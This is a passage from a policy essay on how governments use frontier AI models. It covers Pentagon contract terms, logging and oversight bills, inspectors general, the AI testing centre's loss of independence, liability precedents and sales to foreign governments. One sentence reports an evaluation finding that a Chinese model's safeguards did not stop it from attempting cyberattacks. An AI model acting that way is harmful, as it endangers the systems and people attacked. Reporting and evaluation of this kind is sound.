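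If the developer refused to help at all, its claim to know best would be weak, because it could have helped while limiting and supervising the search. The case for compulsion would be much stronger than it was against Anthropic in February, though the Defense Production Act may not clearly cover an unreleased product. Any order should cover only the search and end when the supplier has fixed the flaw. This follows from the concentration argument, since an agency that kept the model could find other flaws and exploit them in secret. The developer's executives can already do this, so they also need some outside check on how they use a model that nobody else has.

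### A new government inherits the access

Rozenshtein asks readers to imagine a different administration in 2029, which might want to stop using a model from xAI if the company refused to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. In this example, the developer's limits would obstruct policies that many of Anthropic's supporters favour, so those supporters may find it harder to side with the developer than when they distrust the officials involved. Under the democratic argument, the new president would have the right to find another supplier.

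A change of government has already led the Pentagon to challenge existing limits on use. When Michael took over its AI work in August 2025, he found "25 pages of terms and conditions", which he blamed on Biden administration officials. By his account, the terms barred the use of Claude to plan missile or bomb strikes. He called such terms "crazy" and began renegotiating the contracts with all the developers.

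A developer that hands over a model because it trusts the current officials is also giving it to successors it does not know, who will inherit both the access and the limits on use. The next administration will have the weights if they are on the government's own machines, whereas a contract for a hosted service can expire. Training a model's refusals to suit one administration has the same drawback, since the next may inherit the altered copy.

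O'Keefe's expiry dates would help in this case. If approval for a sensitive use lapsed a few months after each new president took office, the new administration would have to ask Congress for approval again, and the developer could decide whether to renew its side of the agreement. If the government had custody of a copy of the model, a lapse would work only if someone could check that officials had stopped running it.

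## Who answers for what a government does with a model

A government is accountable for how it uses a model if its arrangements meet three tests. Someone outside the office that used the model can find out what it did. Someone can stop or change the use by objecting. And if the use was wrong, someone bears the consequences, for example by losing a job, paying compensation or going to prison. An arrangement can meet one test and fail the others, as when a leak reveals an unlawful programme that no court will review.

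Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) explains that commanders and states remain legally responsible for military operations whether or not AI played a part in them. It is much harder to find out what part a model played than who is legally responsible, and nobody can object or assign blame without knowing the model's part.

### Who can see the use

Once a model runs on a classified network or in government custody, its developer sees only what officials choose to share. Any logs stay with the institution that used the model.

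The public sometimes learns about military use of a model by accident. In June 2026, according to Just Security, the Pentagon's chief AI officer disclosed in a sworn declaration, filed in a lawsuit against xAI, that a government version of Grok had contributed to work on the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI platform for choosing targets. During the war with Iran, that work helped send more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours, an average of one target every three minutes, although many teams may have been working at once. The public still doesn't know whether Grok suggested targets or did something more routine, such as summarising documents.

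Detailed logs would help answer such questions. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require AI-assisted weapons to record the data behind each choice of target, the system's decision logic and its operators' actions. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill has a similar requirement. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft bill would also set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

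Such records helped Navy investigators examine the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* on 3 July 1988, which killed all 290 people on board. Crew members had reported that the plane was descending towards the ship. The investigators found from recordings of the ship's Aegis combat system that the plane had been climbing and that Aegis had tracked it correctly. A log of a frontier model's work could similarly show whether an officer ignored a correct answer or accepted a wrong one, but it could not fully explain why the model gave that answer.

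Neither Senate text gives outsiders a regular way to read the records. The HALO Act requires systems that Pentagon staff with security clearances can audit. Congress could go further and have the Pentagon copy the logs automatically to its inspector general, the official who investigates misconduct there. Cleared congressional staff could inspect samples, and the developer could receive counts of errors and refusals without seeing the requests themselves. The main drawback is the security risk, because a foreign spy who obtained the collected logs would learn a great deal about American operations. The logs might also contain personal data about people the government had no reason to keep records on.

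Another Senate bill, in the records of the U.S. Congress, would require that the Pentagon be notified of certain incidents, including previously undisclosed dangerous behaviour by a model. That would help the Pentagon judge its suppliers, but outsiders would learn nothing about how it uses the suppliers' models. Outsiders also have trouble seeing how AI is used in government outside the armed forces. GovExec's *White House* reports that two senior House Democrats have asked for records of President Trump's conversations with AI chatbots, which the White House may be legally required to preserve.

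### The bills of 2026

New rules are most likely to come through the 2027 defence bill, because Congress passes a defence bill every year. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The House draft lacks the Senate's stronger rules on human oversight (Rocco, *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*), so negotiators could still drop them.

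The Senate committee took most of its text from Coons and Reed (2026), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026*.

| Measure | What it adds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Defence act for 2026, section 1061 | The Pentagon must report waivers of its autonomous-weapons directive to Congress | Law |
| Senate draft of the 2027 defence bill | Records of target selection; a repository of failures; operators able to stop a weapon | Through committee in June; awaiting a vote of the full Senate in mid-October |
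| Coons and Reed's bill | Testing and certification of AI weapons | Largely part of the Senate draft |
| Senator Kelly's bill on human responsibility | Training and design that help operators to understand a weapon | Substantial parts are in the Senate draft |
| Schiff's HALO Act | A named commander accountable for each use of force; detailed records; protection for whistleblowers | With the Armed Services Committee since 8 June |
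| Senator Gillibrand's bill | Extra human review of uncertain results; no AI in nuclear targeting | Introduced in June |
| Senator Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act | AI used in force must make no more errors than trained people | Introduced |

The Senate draft would also ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the US, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The Arms Control Association finds the draft's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in the rival Democratic bills. Enforcing even a precise ban would depend on someone noticing a breach.

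Two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require developers to disclose information about their models, as Just Security explains, but neither governs what a federal agency does with a model. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

### Who can object

Congress has the strongest powers to object. Its committees can demand documents, question officials in secret and cut off funding, but in practice the majority party controls these powers. Representative Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the commerce secretary in August about the testing centre. He could set a deadline for answers but could not issue a subpoena on his own.

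Section 1061's waiver reports give Congress some information without a subpoena, including how long the Pentagon expects each waiver to last, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. But Congress doesn't have to approve a waiver, and a use that needs no waiver produces no report.

The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes a single committee drawn from both chambers. The paper focuses mainly on AI that automates AI research, but such a committee could also examine the use of AI across the armed forces, intelligence agencies and civilian departments. Existing committees would have to give up some of their jurisdiction, and the new one would need expert staff with security clearances.

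Inspectors general can read classified files without waiting for a committee vote. The Pentagon's inspector general is less independent than most, because the defense secretary can block an inquiry into sensitive operations or intelligence on national security grounds, but must then explain the decision to Congress. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful that September but did not reinstate anyone.

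Courts can stop a government's use of a model, but only if somebody has standing to sue, meaning a concrete injury that a judge can remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law on foreign surveillance. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that they lacked standing because they could not show that the government had intercepted their communications or certainly would. Someone whose name a model has picked out of purchased location data would usually be in the same position, since officials have no reason to tell them. Anthropic could sue the Pentagon in 2026 because the government had penalised it directly, but it would have had much more trouble suing on behalf of people under surveillance.

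Employees are often the first to know about misuse. American law protects staff of defence contractors who tell an inspector general or Congress about a breach of law connected with a contract, and separate rules cover intelligence staff. These laws deal mainly with illegality, waste and abuse, so an engineer who reported a lawful use that broke only the developer's usage policy might have no protection. The HALO Act would also protect whistleblowers, according to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic's Pentagon Fallout*.

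Britain has a partial answer to the problem of standing. Its Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears complaints about the intelligence agencies, can examine secret evidence and does not require complainants to prove that anyone spied on them. Congress could create a similar body for people who have reason to think that the government used a model to single them out. Congress could also give developers' staff with security clearances a protected right to report to that body.

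The tribunal's history suggests that people should not expect too much. It began work in 2000 and did not rule against the intelligence agencies until February 2015. Much of its evidence is secret, and complainants who lose generally do not learn whether the agencies watched them. Giving developers' staff a right to report would also have a drawback, because the Pentagon might see those staff as informers and keep them further from the work.

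### Who is independent

If outsiders cannot see how a government uses a model, they at least need a trustworthy account of what the model can do. In the US, CAISI is mainly responsible for providing that account. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), still within the Commerce Department.

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been told they would report informally to a White House office. The story, which ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relied on two former government officials who knew of the discussions and spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the AI industry.

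The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about the centre. It said in a statement that the president had set up a Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned his science advisers to write a report on risks, and would ensure "continued U.S. leadership on SI".

The Information said in October that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the official reason was that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the White House's decisions on AI. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre.

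The coordination problem may well be real, since the NSA, CISA and the Treasury all take part in the review under Executive Order 14409. Some people also told the Associated Press that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. But Cairncross's office had asked developers to delay British testing, so the centre's officials would report to someone with a policy to defend.

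The centre had little protection even before this. In April Collin Burns lost the director's job after four days, and Khanna wrote that many people blamed the administration's hostility to Burns's former employer, Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

The centre has also published much less. In June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told it to pause public reports on models while the government carried out the June executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Members of both parties have objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026)). In July the centre and UK AISI still released a joint assessment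 of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. But the assessment gave the public no new information about the American models that the government buys.

Congress could give the centre a director with a fixed term, its own budget line and a legal duty to publish an unclassified summary of each evaluation within, say, 90 days. The Government Accountability Office could check the summaries against the classified results. Matching the British budget would cost about $70 million more a year. The fixed term might be the weakest part of the plan, because Supreme Court decisions since 2020 have narrowed Congress's power to protect agency heads from dismissal, but the duty to publish would still bind a replacement director.

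In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked for binding federal standards and mandatory, independent audits (ARI, 2026). The letter concerned the safety of developers' models, not how agencies use them, but auditors with the right clearances could examine both.

### Who pays when a model errs

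Suppose a model wrongly identifies a bus as a troop carrier, an officer accepts the result and a missile kills the passengers. Their families might blame the state, the contractor that built the targeting system or the developer that trained the model.

People abroad who were harmed by the US military's use of a model would have great difficulty suing the government or the lab in an American court. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence, but excludes claims arising from combat in wartime or harm in foreign countries. After a US Navy cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of the dead sued both the government and companies that had built the ship's Aegis combat system. A federal appeals court rejected both sets of claims in 1992. In 1996 the US agreed to pay the families $61.8 million, without admitting liability, to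 settle a case that Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice.

Suppliers have another defence. In 1983 David Boyle, a Marine pilot, drowned when he could not escape his helicopter after it crashed into the sea. His father sued the manufacturer over the design of the escape hatch. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a military supplier is not liable for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of any danger it knew about and the government did not.

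This defence is hard to apply to a frontier model. Nobody can write precise specifications for how a general-purpose model will answer every question, so a developer might fail to meet the first condition. If the government has fine-tuned the weights, the developer can reply that the faulty model is no longer its product. The duty to warn is easier to apply, and it would give developers a strong reason to tell the Pentagon about the faults they find.

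Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, puts more responsibility on developers. She told Small Wars Journal (2026) that the more autonomous a system is, the more its developers' decisions determine the outcome. That is a good reason to hold a developer liable for a fault it concealed, but a weaker one if a commander used the model for something it was never meant to do and the developer could not see the operation.

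The HALO Act would require the Pentagon to identify, for each use of force or class of uses, a commander who is accountable however much the AI contributed. The bill defines that person as the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the weapon, which should prevent the armed forces from blaming a junior operator. But a senior officer cannot personally check hundreds of targets a day. The scholar Tsotniashvili warned in Small Wars Journal that human oversight has to be "meaningful rather than ceremonial".

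Investigators also need to establish what went wrong. During the Iran war, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab. Nobody has publicly attributed it to an AI error, and Just Security cites reports that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. When Just Security published its article, the Pentagon had not publicly completed its investigation, so outsiders could not tell whether a model played any part.

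Victims of errors at home can sue more easily, but the state may still pay most of the compensation. Between 1999 and 2015 Britain's Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches, using evidence from Horizon, a faulty accounting system supplied by the Japanese company Fujitsu. By mid-2025 victims had received more than £1 billion, almost all of it public money. Fujitsu had accepted a moral duty to contribute but had not yet agreed on a sum.

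### The telephone companies and the immunity of 2008

After the September 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to collect some Americans' international communications, and records of many domestic calls, without the court orders that surveillance law normally required. The agency needed the telephone companies' help, and officials gave the companies letters stating that the president had authorised the programme and, in nearly every case, that the attorney general had found it lawful. For a few weeks in 2004 the Justice Department would not certify the programme as lawful, and the president's lawyer signed instead.

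At least one company, the Denver telephone company Qwest, refused to hand over its customers' call records without a court order. Its former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, later claimed that the government had withheld contracts in retaliation. He made the claim while fighting insider trading charges, and no court upheld it.

The *New York Times* revealed the programme in December 2005. Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, then gave a campaign group documents about a secret room in San Francisco where he said the company copied internet traffic for the NSA. Customers filed more than 40 lawsuits. In July 2006 a federal judge refused to dismiss the main case against AT&T, although the government argued that hearing it would expose state secrets.

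Congress ended the lawsuits with the FISA Amendments Act of July 2008. The act required judges to dismiss a case if the attorney general certified that the company had acted on a written request stating that the programme was lawful and authorised by the president. Judges could check that substantial evidence supported the certificate, but they did not have to decide whether the programme had been legal. The trial judge dismissed the cases in 2009, an appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in 2012.

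The act's supporters argued, reasonably, that the companies could not examine the secret legal reasoning behind the letters, and that a government needs firms to help quickly after a terrorist attack. But customers could not easily sue the government instead, because it could invoke state secrets and its own immunity. One case against the NSA lasted from 2008 to 2022 without a ruling on whether the surveillance was lawful. Neither the companies nor the government paid the customers anything, even though the public had found out about the surveillance and the customers had objected. The act did order inspectors general to review the programme, and they published an unclassified report in 2009.

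An "any lawful use" clause puts a developer in much the same position as the telephone companies. The government assures the developer that the use will be legal and keeps the details secret. If a court later finds a surveillance programme unlawful, the developer will probably ask Congress for protection, and it has some reason to expect help because Congress gave the telephone companies immunity in 2008. A company that expects immunity has less reason to ask hard questions before it signs.

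In 2008 the Senate voted down a better arrangement, proposed by Senators Arlen Specter and Sheldon Whitehouse. The government would have replaced the companies as defendant, so the companies would have escaped liability but their customers could still have pursued their claims in court. Congress could adopt this rule for AI before the next scandal. A developer would qualify only if it had a written legal opinion from the attorney general and had disclosed the faults it knew about. Taxpayers would pay the damages, and Congress would also have to let judges examine secret evidence, since otherwise the government could use secrecy to end the case.

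### Which governments

American developers sell to many governments, and any of them can ask for the "any lawful use" clause that the Pentagon asked for. The clause works badly as a general rule because each country writes its own laws. If a developer accepts the clause from Washington because it thinks a government should decide what is lawful, it has no principled reason to refuse the same clause to a government whose laws allow it to jail critics or track a religious minority.

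In 2010 the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and India threatened to block the messaging services of Research In Motion, the Canadian maker of BlackBerry, unless their security agencies got more access. That August the company published a single set of principles for every country. It would give access only under national law and judicial oversight, give no more than its competitors did, refuse to weaken its encrypted service for businesses, and make no special deals. By 2011 it was running a facility in Mumbai to handle Indian requests for consumer messages. The limit on the business service was the easiest to defend because the company did not hold its customers' encryption keys. An AI developer holds its model's weights, so it cannot use that defence.

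Developers could follow their home government's foreign policy and sell wherever export law allows. This rule is the simplest to administer, but it does not govern how a permitted customer behaves. A published list of forbidden uses that applied to every government would be fairer. Anthropic's two exceptions could have been such a list, although a developer could not enforce them once a government had custody of the model.

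A stricter rule would make the kind of handover depend on the three tests of accountability. Most governments could test the model on the developer's machines. A government could use a hosted model if the developer could log the use and end the service. A government would receive custody of the model only if independent courts or auditors could examine the logs and employees could safely report abuse.

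The developer would lose some sales under this rule, and a government that it turned away could download a Chinese model with published weights. The company would also be judging the institutions of foreign states without a mandate from their voters or from Americans. It could rely on an outside body's ratings. The rule would be most awkward to apply to the company's own government. The US has independent courts and auditors, but its classified uses of AI would only partly pass the tests. The US government also has the most power to penalise an American developer for refusing.

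Democracies also make troubling demands. In early 2025 Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide a way into its customers' encrypted backups, reportedly including those of users abroad. Apple withdrew its strongest form of encryption from British customers instead of building a way in. American officials objected strongly, and that August the US director of national intelligence said Britain had agreed to drop the demand. Apple had its home government to argue its case, which a developer in a dispute with Washington cannot count on.

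America's allies are entitled to little. The order of June 2026 cut off their access to two models without notice. They have no vote in Congress and few ways to bring a case in American courts. European law does not help them oversee military use either, because the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

An agreement between governments could promise allies notice before the US withdraws a model, continued service for hospitals and power companies, and a share of the test results. A precedent is the Mutual Defence Agreement, which the US and Britain signed in 1958, twelve years after Congress cut Britain off from atomic research. It still governs their nuclear cooperation. By 1958 Britain had tested its own hydrogen bomb, which made it a more useful partner. An ally with no frontier developer would have less to offer. The US would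 have to give up some of its freedom to act within hours, and the ally would probably have to accept American rules on who may use the model and how to store it.
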